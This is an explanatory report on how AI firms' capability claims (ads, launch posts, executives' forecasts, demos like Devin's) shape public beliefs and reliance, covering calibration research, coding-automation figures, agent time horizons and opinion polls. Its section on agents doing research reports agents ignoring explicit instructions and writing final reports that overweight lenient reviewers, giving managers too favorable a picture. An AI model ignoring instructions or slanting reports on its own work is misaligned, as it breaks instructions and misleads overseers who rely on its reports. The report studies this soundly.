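# How AI companies' capability claims shape public beliefs and reliance on their products

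## How capability claims reach users, and what calibration and reliance mean

A capability claim is any statement, name, image or demonstration by which a seller conveys what an AI product can do. Examples include the words "AI tutor" in an app's title, a chart that ranks a new model above its rivals on a programming test, and a chief executive's prediction of what next year's version will do. Sellers of every kind of product promote it, but buyers of AI have unusual trouble checking the claims. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do some tasks very well and fail at others that look no harder. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that the models can state fabrications in the same fluent, confident language as facts. Users who cannot tell good output from bad by looking at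 it need other information to judge the product's reliability, and the seller's account is often the first they encounter.

Whether that account misleads people is a question for both advertising regulators and psychologists. Psychologists have studied operators' trust in machines for decades, including in cockpits and control rooms.

### Where people meet the claims

Television reaches the broadest audience. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic (the maker of the chatbot Claude) together spent about $399 million on scheduled US television in 2025 and another $266 million in 2026 by April 20, according to figures the ad tracker iSpot gave Marketing Brew (2026). Several of them advertised during the Super Bowl, the American football final, which drew 125.6 million US viewers in February 2026, according to the final count from Nielsen (2026), the audience-measurement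 company. Of the 66 commercials that evening, 15 either promoted AI companies or were made using AI, according to iSpot figures in another Marketing Brew (2026) article. AdImpact, which counted more narrowly, found 12. Some of the ads presented AI as a way for viewers to do things they could not do before, while others presented it as relief from work.

Online advertising is more selective because the buyer chooses who sees it. Brands spent an estimated $1.3 billion on digital ads promoting AI features in the first five months of 2026, 48% more than a year earlier, according to data from the research firm Sensor Tower reported by Marketing Brew (2026). In the same months, OpenAI aimed more of its ChatGPT advertising at the Midwest, the Mountain West and the South, where the market is less saturated, according to Sensor Tower (Marketing Brew, 2026). People who have used these products least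 may be seeing a growing share of the ads.

Product names and store descriptions have a smaller audience, but they reach people who are about to install the product or already have it open. Users also see the name each time they use the product, whereas a television spot ends after thirty seconds. Sensor Tower counted more than 200,000 phone apps that promote AI features in their descriptions, and estimated that ChatGPT had a billion monthly users in May 2026.

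AI companies announce new models in launch posts, which usually include benchmark charts comparing models' scores on standard tests. The readers are mostly developers, business buyers, journalists and enthusiasts. Few other people seem to see these posts. Pew Research Center (2025) found from browsing records that 49% of its respondents visited a page mainly about AI in a month, and the typical visitor did so only a handful of times. Those pages included chatbots' own sites and long news articles, so the readership of launch posts must be smaller. Companies address these readers and the wider public at the same time. In the week before the 2026 Super Bowl, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a flagship model while they quarreled over the television ads (Fortune, 2026).

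Staged demonstrations and executives' interviews first reach much the same specialist audience, then reach more people as clips and headlines. The seller can choose a demonstration task that the product does well. Claims made in interviews are often about products that do not exist yet.

The press carries companies' capability claims to people who don't follow the companies directly. Studies seem to disagree about how news coverage treats those claims. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* summarizes a 2018 study of six British outlets over eight months, in which nearly 60% of articles on AI focused on industry products, announcements and initiatives. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67% of the people the New York Times quoted in a sample of AI articles from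 early 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. But *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading US dailies, found a mostly cautious tone, which was warmer when developers or vendors were the only ones discussing their own tools. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) also found that North American coverage leans toward cautionary stories.

These findings conflict less than they first appear to, because Barakat counted who speaks and the newer studies measured tone. A gloomy article can still make a very strong claim about what AI can do. For example, "AI will cause mass job loss" is bad news, but it makes sense only if the technology is powerful.

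Exposure to information about AI is uneven. In a Pew Research Center survey, 60% of Americans with postgraduate degrees had heard a lot about AI, compared with 38% of those with a high school education or less. Among adults under 30, the share who had heard a lot rose from a third in 2022 to 62%.

### How common AI claims are in advertising

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which regulates advertising in the UK, found about 16,000 unique paid ads relating to AI between July and September 2024. The count, published in *‘AI’ as a Marketing Term* (November 2024), comes from a monitoring system that collects over three million ads a month from social media, search, and web and mobile display, and uses AI to filter them.

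Most of these were aimed at businesses rather than the general public, with 68% for products such as accounting and cybersecurity software. Another 13% were for what the ASA calls "AI-native" products, including chatbots, image generators, language tutors and companionship apps. Established consumer goods with added AI features, mainly computers and phones, made up 9%, and the remaining 10% were miscellaneous or hard to classify.

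The ASA also sorted claims by their wording, but only for established consumer goods (about 1,500 ads by 175 advertisers). About 70% of these claims were general, such as "AI phone" or "AI-powered", and didn't explain how the AI would benefit the buyer. The other 30% named a function, such as live translation of calls, or an improvement in performance. The ASA gives no such breakdown for AI-native products, but says their ads tend to be more specific. One of its examples promises that the customer will speak like a native in 30 days. Customers can check that promise against their results, but they have to guess what an "AI-powered" product can do.

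The 16,000 ads can't be converted into a share of all advertising, because the ASA picked them for relating to AI and published no total. A later ASA study on environmental claims did give a share, about 61,000 of 7.7 million ads, or roughly 1%. The ASA also didn't test whether the AI products did what the ads claimed. The sample is more than two years old, and spending has grown a good deal since.

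### From a claim to its consequences

Suppose a company advertises an AI tutor that marks algebra homework. A parent sees the ad and comes to trust the marks. She stops checking the work herself, and her son uses a wrong method in an exam. This example has four steps: a company makes a claim, someone forms a belief, the belief changes how they use the product, and that use has consequences. Public argument about AI hype tends to skip from the claim to the consequences. Research mostly covers one step at a time, and evidence for one step is not evidence for the next.

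Advertising budgets show that people encountered a claim, but not that they believed it. Viewers' reactions to the AI ads at the Super Bowl were "sharply negative", according to Marketing Brew. Using a product can also shape beliefs about it, without any advertising. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants, who misjudged how much time AI saves by more after using it than before, and then used it more.

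People's beliefs about a chatbot's reliability can be a poor guide to whether they rely on it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 123 undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, gave a new answer after each conversation, and learned whether it was right. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. These students later rated its reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, yet 61% of them adopted its answer in the fifth conversation, compared with the roughly 40% expected from guessing. This was partly reasonable, because they had little confidence in their own answer to the fifth question.

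Other work also suggests that knowing AI's limitations does not always keep people from relying on it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI shallow and bad at mathematics but still relied on it heavily, partly because asking a human expert risked embarrassment. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomized experiment with 400 participants as the most direct evidence so far that warnings change awareness more readily than behavior. Ibrahim and colleagues explain more generally that trust guides people's intention to rely on AI, but saving time and reducing workload also push them toward relying on it.

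Using a chatbot's answers can also have little effect on people's results. Across all the groups in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the chatbot persuaded students in 79% of the final conversations, but their accuracy only went from 51% to 47%. Accuracy changed little because the design made the chatbot right about half the time. Outside the laboratory, where nobody sets the error rate, the harm depends on how often the product is wrong and how serious each mistake is.

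Different kinds of evidence cover different parts of the path from a company's claim to a user's reliance on its product. Experiments that vary the description of a model and then ask for a rating measure beliefs, but not what people do afterward. The legal test for deception also looks mainly at what a reasonable consumer would take from an advertisement. Chat records start later, once people are using the product. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that these records preserve what users say next but leave private beliefs and subsequent decisions largely unobserved. Accident reports start after someone has relied on a system and come to harm, and they often don't record what that person had seen or heard about it.

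### Calibration and reliance

Calibration is the match between how reliable a user thinks a system is and how reliable it is. The idea comes from research on industrial automation, where John Lee and Katrina See defined it in 2004 as "the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capabilities". *From Process to Evidence* (2026) applies this definition to lawyers. A lawyer is well calibrated if they expect nine in ten of a research tool's citations to be sound and nine in ten are.

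Reliance is what the user does. There are two ways to get it wrong:

- **Overreliance** means accepting a system's output, or leaving it unchecked, when it is wrong or checking was worth the cost. A programmer overrelies when she ships AI-written code with a security hole that she had the expertise to find.
- **Underreliance** means rejecting or not using a system's output when using it would have given a better result. A quiz player who sticks to a wrong answer after the AI has offered the right one underrelies.

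Appropriate reliance avoids both, as when the lawyer keeps the nine sound citations and strikes out the invented one. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, sets out the possibilities in a grid like this one.

| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
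| Output is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

The grid's flaw is that users do not know which row they are in. Passi and colleagues quote an example from the researchers Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld. A person gets 60% of decisions right alone, and the AI gets 99.999% right, so over 100,000 decisions the person would make 40,000 mistakes and the AI one. Anyone in that position who is unsure of an answer should follow the AI. High trust in such a reliable system is good calibration, and its one mistake does not make following it a bad policy. Fok and Weld therefore judge reliance by the accuracy a user could expect beforehand, rather than by how each case turned out, as in the grid.

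A user's mistaken belief about a system's accuracy does harm when it changes her decision about whether to check the output. Let *p* be the chance that an output is right, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one, and *c* the cost of a check that would catch the error. Checking is worthwhile when (1 − *p*) × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose a mistake costs $500, a check costs $2, and the system is right 99% of the time. The expected loss from not checking is $5, so the user should check. If an advertisement has persuaded her that the system is right 99.9% of the time, she puts the expected loss at 50 cents and skips the check, so the advertisement has caused overreliance. But if the true figure is 90% and the advertisement has persuaded her that it is 95%, her belief is further from the truth and her behavior doesn't change, because checking is worthwhile at either figure.

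Underestimating a product also has drawbacks. Someone who tried a weak early version and still judges the product by that experience may be doing work themselves that the current version does better. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) analyzes both overestimation and underestimation in a formal model of a worker deciding what to delegate to an AI system. In the model, workers who overestimate the system's success rate delegate too much, and quality falls in a wider range of cases. Workers who underestimate it avoid some of that harm but also miss some of the gains.

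Underreliance was a more common failure than overreliance in at least one setting. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), human teams played a quiz game with AI help. They missed 3.9% of the chances to be helped, and the AI misled them on 1.7% of the occasions when they had started with the right answer. But when the game's two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, the teams gave up a correct one more than 10% of the time.

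Surveys that ask people how much they trust AI cannot show whether that trust is warranted. A score of six out of seven may be too high for one product and too low for another, and *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) criticizes much of the research for still relying on such global ratings. Counting how often people follow the advice is better, but it can overstate overreliance, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. When a user and a system make the same mistake, the traditional count records overreliance, although the user may have been wrong before seeing the advice. Ten of the 22 experiments avoid this by recording the user's own answer first and then looking only at cases where the user and the system disagree. They measure how often people who began wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who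 began right rejected bad advice. The experiments are a limited guide to ordinary use, since 20 of the 22 tested novices and seven simulated the AI.

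## What claims of the end of coding and of autonomous agents assert

To judge whether a capability claim misled people, we first have to work out what the seller asserted and whether it was true. This is difficult with the boldest claims about AI, such as "coding is over" and "our agent works autonomously", because each combines several assertions, and some of those have come true.

### Five kinds of claim

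Sellers convey what a product can do in at least five ways, and each needs different evidence to refute it.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claim about the present | "AI writes 75% of our new code" | A count by the same method that gives a lower figure |
| Forecast | "AI will write 95% of code within five years" | The date arrives and the share is lower |
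| Demonstration | A video of an agent finishing a freelance job | Signs that someone staged it, or repeated runs in which the agent usually fails |
| Claim implied by wording | The title "AI software engineer" | Evidence of what readers take the title to mean, plus a test in which the product can't do it |
| Vague praise | "A revolution in software" | Nothing |

A factual claim that gives a percentage means little until the seller explains what it counted. AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, with human developers reviewing it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Google hasn't explained publicly whether it counts lines, accepted suggestions or finished changes, so outsiders can't check the number or compare it with another company's.

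Sellers can also make a specific claim and publish nothing to support it. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had helped train a smaller one and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that OpenAI didn't mention this in the model's system card, an 81-page technical report.

A forecast can be proved wrong only if it gives a date and a quantity. In about April 2025, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said he believed AI would generate 95% of code within five years, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. That forecast cannot be proved false until 2030. Many other forecasts say only that something "may" or "might" happen, so the speaker can later claim to have raised only a possibility.

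A demonstration proves that the product did something once. Viewers tend to assume that it would usually do the same, and the seller rarely tells them how many attempts came before the one shown. An agent that succeeds one time in seven has about a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, so a company with a weak product can nearly always film a success if it keeps trying. Only repeated runs on tasks that the seller didn't choose can show how often the product works.

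A claim can be implied by wording that is literally true, or too vague to be true or false. Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" is the best-known example. A critic has to find out what people think the name means before testing whether the product can do it. Vague praise can't be tested, although it may still put a buyer in a good mood.

### What the speakers said about coding

Three executives and researchers have made some of the clearest statements about the end of coding.

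- Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024 that his industry's job was to create computing technology "such that nobody has to program". He added: "Everybody in the world is now a programmer." He presented this as the opposite of the usual advice that children should learn computer science.
- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations on March 10, 2025 that in three to six months AI would be writing 90% of the code. In twelve months, he said, it might be writing "essentially all of the code".
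- Amodei went further at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. He said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most, maybe all, of what software engineers do from end to end.
- Benoit Schillings of Google DeepMind said in a 2026 conference talk that the time for the minutiae of writing code "is gone", according to the transcript on Conffab.

Huang's remarks combined a goal for his industry, a claim about the present and career advice. Many retellings of Amodei's prediction leave out a qualification he added in 2025, that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and make the design decisions. He expected AI to make programmers more productive while that lasted, and eventually to take over those tasks too. Schillings added, "Software engineering is not about writing code."

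The phrase "end of coding" combines four claims: AI writes most code, AI completes its assigned tasks without help, companies will need fewer programmers, and people no longer need to learn to program. Any one of these could be true even if the next is false.

### AI writes most code

This has come true at some of the leading AI companies. Besides Google's 75%, Anthropic reported that AI had generated more than 80% of the code merged into its production codebase by May 2026, according to PulseAugur's *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science*. People who dismissed Amodei's March 2025 prediction as sales talk were wrong about the direction of change. At the time, Microsoft's chief executive put the AI-written share at 20% to 30%, and only in some projects.

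Amodei's dates were too early for Google. His six-month period ended in September 2025, and Google's share that autumn was 50%, not the 90% he had forecast. When his twelve-month period ended in March 2026, Google was still well short of "essentially all". Amodei said in October 2025 that the 90% forecast had come true at Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. He may well have been right about those companies, but his March 2025 forecast referred to "the code" without naming any company.

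All of these figures are companies' counts of their own code, and most of the companies sell the tools that write it. Some have also told their staff to use AI. TechSpot reports that Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025. "Assisted" is a looser standard than "written", and at a company with such targets, a rising share partly reflects employees' compliance with them.

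Even an accurate figure for how much code AI writes doesn't measure how much of the work it does. Suppose an engineer spends a morning working out which of three databases should hold customers' addresses. If an AI system then writes the 400 lines that move them there, it has written all of the code even though the engineer did most of the thinking.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's own October safety report on one of its models, found that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. AI can therefore write three quarters of a company's new code while people stay involved in most code changes. The report also found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google's AI research and development, although AI was automating some components.

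Other statements about speed are more optimistic. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) covers an interview, given a month after the safety report, in which Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors "a major factor" in the lab's growing capabilities. The two accounts may not contradict each other, because "a major factor" is not a specific amount and the lab could have sped up in between. But only the report gives a finding that someone could check.

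Anthropic put the rise in its engineers' output at eightfold per quarter. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, estimated that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If both figures are roughly right, most of the extra output didn't lead to faster progress, as one would expect if writing code was only one of several bottlenecks.

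### AI finishes the tasks it gets without help

METR produces the best-known measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes them. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

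METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the "27 hours" figure measures how hard a task is, and that agents typically finish several times faster than people when they succeed. The figure is easy to mistake for how long an agent can work alone. The people in the comparison are also new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, so an engineer who knows the code might need much less than 27 hours for the same job.

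The 50% success rate matters a great deal when a job has several parts. Suppose a company gives an agent three independent tasks at its 27-hour horizon and needs all three done. The chance that the agent completes all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. With shorter tasks, on which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, the chance rises to about 51%. For a 95% chance of completing all three, the agent would have to succeed on each about 98% of the time. METR doesn't publish horizons for reliability that high, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks.

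In practice, an agent's successes cluster on particular tasks. METR gives the example of an agent running GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. Of the tasks close to its horizon, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the company's three tasks are alike enough to fall in the same group, and the agent succeeds half the time in the mixed group, the chance of finishing all three is 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/8), or 37.5%. Someone who has learned which tasks the agent can do will do better still by giving the rest to people, but a buyer who has only heard "27 hours" doesn't know which tasks those are.

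The 27-hour figure is also less certain than the trend behind it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

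Forecasters without a product to sell have also found this hard to predict. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after a new model had scored around 12 hours, she called that guess much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In November her colleagues reported 27 hours, which is close to her original guess, although they measured it on harder tasks.

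Agents do worse on the work employees give them than on METR's tasks, which, unlike most jobs, are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much coding agents were speeding up the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They managed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. If a 27-hour horizon carried over to this work, agents should finish far more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

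Other tests closer to real work give similar results. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, though METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

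AI finishes many tasks without help, including some that would take a skilled person several days. It is most reliable when the task is well defined and a computer can check the answer. Amodei's window of six to twelve months for AI to do most or all of a software engineer's job ends in January 2027. People still contribute to about 88% of code changes at Google, so doing all of the job looks out of reach by then. Whether AI will do most of it depends on whether one counts lines of code, tasks or hours, which Amodei didn't specify.

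### Companies will need fewer programmers

The claim that companies will need fewer programmers doesn't follow from the other assertions. The number of programmers a company needs is the amount of software it wants divided by what each programmer can produce. If AI doubles each programmer's output and the company wants no more software, it needs half as many programmers. If cheaper software leads it to want 60% more, it needs 80% as many. If it wants three times as much, it needs 50% more programmers than it has now.

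The evidence from 2025 was mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of US payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak, while older developers' employment had held up. The drop coincided with the spread of AI tools, but also with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, and economists still disagree about how much of it to blame on AI. The same year, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that jobs for software developers and testers would grow 15% between 2024 and 2034, while jobs for "computer programmers", a much smaller occupation that mainly turns other people's designs into code, would fall 6%.

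Those figures suggest that the assertion had come partly true for beginners but not for the profession as a whole. They are older than the agents of 2026, so they aren't conclusive evidence of what happens next.

### People need not learn to program

Huang's claim that everybody is now a programmer is true in a limited sense. A person who has never written code can describe a small app in plain English and often get one that works.

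That person may not be able to tell whether it is safe. In 2025 developers who worked for a competitor examined 1,645 apps built with Lovable, a tool that turns descriptions into websites, and found that 170 of them let outsiders read users' data. The apps looked finished, and noticing the fault required knowing how databases control access. Tools have improved since then, but a user without that knowledge still has to trust that the tool has made the app safe.

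Schillings (2026), in *Research to Reality with Google DeepMind*, argued that architecture, planning and understanding large codebases remain difficult for AI. He told his audience that people learn what software engineering is when they join a company, find 35 million lines of code and have to change some of them. He works for a company that sells coding models, so he had no obvious reason to understate what they can do.

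As career advice, Huang's remark is about the job market that the children of 2024 will enter in the 2030s, so nobody can check it yet. As a description of 2026, it is true for people making small programs for themselves, but not for people responsible for software that others depend on.

### Three meanings of "autonomous"

Sellers use "autonomous" to mean at least three different things. It can mean that an agent continues from one step to the next without prompting, that it reaches a correct result without human help, or that a user can reasonably accept its work without checking it.

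An agent can have one of these abilities and lack the others. A program that runs every night, looks for outdated software and proposes updates acts without prompts. If half of its updates break something, it still needs help to finish. Even if 99% of them work, a hospital should probably have someone check each one, because a single bad update could shut down its records system. So a seller can't promise that an agent is safe to leave unchecked without knowing what the buyer will use it for.

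People tend to hear the strongest meaning, while companies often have evidence only for the weakest.

#### Devin

Cognition introduced its agent Devin in March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer" and described it as autonomous. The launch made several of the kinds of claim in the table above. The factual claim was that Devin had resolved 13.86% of a sample of real software issues from SWE-bench, a standard test, without assistance. This was a large advance on the previous best unassisted result of 1.96%, but Devin still failed on about six in seven issues, which few people would guess from the title "software engineer".

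Cognition also released a video that it said showed Devin completing a paid job from the freelancing site Upwork. Carl Brown, a software developer with a YouTube channel, reviewed the video in April 2024. He found that the customer had asked for instructions on running a particular model in the cloud, and that Devin hadn't delivered them. Some of the errors Devin fixed on screen were in code it had just written. The video showed a real agent at work, but it didn't support the claim that Devin had done the customer's job.

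In January 2025 three developers at Answer.AI, a research lab, reported on a month of using Devin. It succeeded at three of the 20 tasks they gave it and failed at 14, and the other three were inconclusive. They couldn't predict which tasks would work, and Devin sometimes spent days on approaches that could never have succeeded. Its 15% success rate was close to Cognition's benchmark score. The match may be luck, since the tasks were different and there were few of them, but the score would have given a reader a better idea of the product than the title.

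Once a person had given Devin a task, it acted without further prompts, but it only occasionally finished without help. Cognition's launch post promised that Devin would "independently complete tasks for you to review". The job title made it easy to take "autonomous" to mean that no review was necessary, but Cognition never said that Devin was safe to leave unchecked.

Devin got better. Cognition reported in late 2025 that customers were merging 67% of Devin's proposed changes, up from 34% a year earlier. It described Devin as senior-level at understanding a codebase but junior at carrying out work. The figures are the company's own and cover only the tasks customers chose to give Devin, but the improvement is in line with that of other agents. People who had dismissed Devin after the Upwork video would have had good reason to try it again.

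#### Agents as researchers

Kirgis and colleagues tested more recent agents on a harder kind of work. They took the central questions of two AI papers and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Neither paper was public when the experiments ran, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, hardware for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

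The agents needed very few prompts. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in three times: to fix a bug in the software around the model, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who made predictions wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Someone who judged the agents by their engineering alone would have called them autonomous.

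The agents didn't finish the research, though. Both papers were clear rejections, scoring two and one out of six. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the human authors', but dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Leaving the agents unchecked would have been a mistake, although Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents had sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats when they should have changed direction, and in their final reports they gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer. They also ignored explicit instructions, including the page limit. A manager who read only the final reports would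 have had too favorable a picture.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the same failings, so the choice of model or software probably doesn't explain them. Stronger models have come out since. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR (2026) found Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.2, substantially better than an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate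 AI research and development. METR was not paid for that evaluation, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

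## What the public believes AI can do

Surveys do not show that the public accepts the boldest claims about AI. Many Americans believe chatbots have a kind of accuracy they lack, but they also expect AI agents to improve far more slowly than the agents have been improving. Few polls cover beliefs about chatbot accuracy or the pace of agents' progress. Most measure whether people use, like or fear AI, which reveals little about what they think it can do.

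### What people mean by "AI"

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults, "What technology comes to mind when you first think of AI?" People answered in their own words. About three in ten named chatbots in general or a brand such as ChatGPT, 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, 7% named images and videos, and 3% named search engines (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). So when a pollster asks whether "AI" is trustworthy, respondents may be thinking of technologies as different as chatbots and science-fiction robots.

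The same survey found that about half of adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66% of adults under 30 use them, compared with 23% of those 65 and older. Use was also higher in upper-income households (66%) than in lower-income ones (41%).

Other polls give different figures. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that only 27% of Americans had never used AI tools, a broader category than chatbots. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of adults in a May Elon University poll had used a large language model in the past week, whereas Pew found that 49% used chatbots at all. It seems more likely that these two polls reached different kinds of people and counted different things as use than that use jumped by a third in three months. Because polls can differ this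 much on a simple question about behavior, polls on vaguer matters should be read with caution.

Pew also asked about the pace of AI. According to Good Morning America, 63% said it was advancing too quickly, 19% at the right pace and 2% too slowly. These answers measure whether people approve of the pace, not how fast they think AI is improving. Someone who thinks AI has barely improved since 2023 can still find that too fast.

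### How people think a chatbot answers

The Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the pollster Tavern Research tested factual beliefs more directly. In August 2025 they asked 2,301 US adults what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a reanalysis of their data on Punya Mishra's blog, gives the results:

- 45% said it was "looking up the exact answer in a database".
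- 28% said it was guessing which words should come next, based on patterns it had learned. The pollsters counted this as correct.
- 21% said it was following a script of prewritten responses.
- 6% said a human in the background was writing each answer.

Using chatbots made almost no difference. Among regular users, 27% chose the correct answer and 44% chose the database.

The reanalysis argues that people who think chatbots look up answers in a database are likely to trust them too much. That is plausible, since an answer from a database sounds more dependable than a guess, but the poll didn't ask people how often they expected a chatbot to be wrong. The scoring is also a little harsh. A language model does produce its reply piece by piece from learned patterns, but by August 2025 the main chatbots could also search the web and answer from what they found. Someone who had seen ChatGPT list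 its sources had some reason to say that it looks things up.

About half of respondents (51%) knew that "hallucination" means an AI system makes things up. Another 21% thought it meant the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. Users did no better than non-users (49% against 52%). The question partly tests vocabulary, though, and people can notice a chatbot's mistakes without knowing the word for them. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that 57% of those who get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes.

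How much people seem to trust chatbots depends heavily on how the question is worded. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) asked 2,002 adults in December 2025 how far they trusted the accuracy of information from chatbots, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". Between 63% and 70% trusted it at least somewhat on public services, elections, climate change, health and legal matters, compared with 38% on personal relationships. On most topics, people trusted chatbots less than experts, search engines, and friends and family, but more than newspapers and television.

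In a US poll from September 2024, only 8% of Americans thought that chatbots' results were always or often based on factual information, according to ABC News' *Most Americans don't trust AI-powered election information*. Part of the difference from the UK result is probably real, because the surveys took place 15 months apart in different countries. But "at least somewhat" is also a much lower bar than "always or often". And the UK sample came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. It matched the population on age, gender and region, but 93% of participants had used a chatbot, compared with 58% nationally in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC.

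Like other surveys of trust, neither measures calibration. To measure it, a pollster would have to ask something like "Out of 100 questions about tax, how many would ChatGPT get right?" and then test ChatGPT on those 100 tax questions. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) has the same limitation. In April 2026, 35% of the 1,082 US citizens in its sample said they could always or usually tell a video of a real person from one made by AI, but YouGov didn't test this by showing them videos.

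### Distrusting the company and overrating the product

Reports on "attitudes to AI" often combine beliefs about what AI can do, trust in the companies that make it, and hopes or fears for society, even though answers can be positive on one and negative on another.

| Subject | What the pollster asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a chatbot does when it answers (Searchlight, August 2025) | 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database |
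| Trust in companies | Whether US companies will develop and use AI responsibly (Pew, February 2026) | About 60% were not confident |
| Hopes and fears | AI's effect on society over the next 20 years (Pew, February 2026) | 40% expected a negative effect, 16% a positive one |

A single poll question can mix beliefs about what AI can do with beliefs about how it will affect people. The Elon University poll asked people to choose between two statements. 64% chose the one saying that AI undermines people's sense of purpose "by replacing human beings in most tasks", and 36% chose the one saying that AI lets people find greater purpose "by freeing human beings from most routine tasks". Both statements assume that AI will take over most tasks of some kind. Anyone who doubted this had no answer to pick, so the poll doesn't measure how many people believe it.

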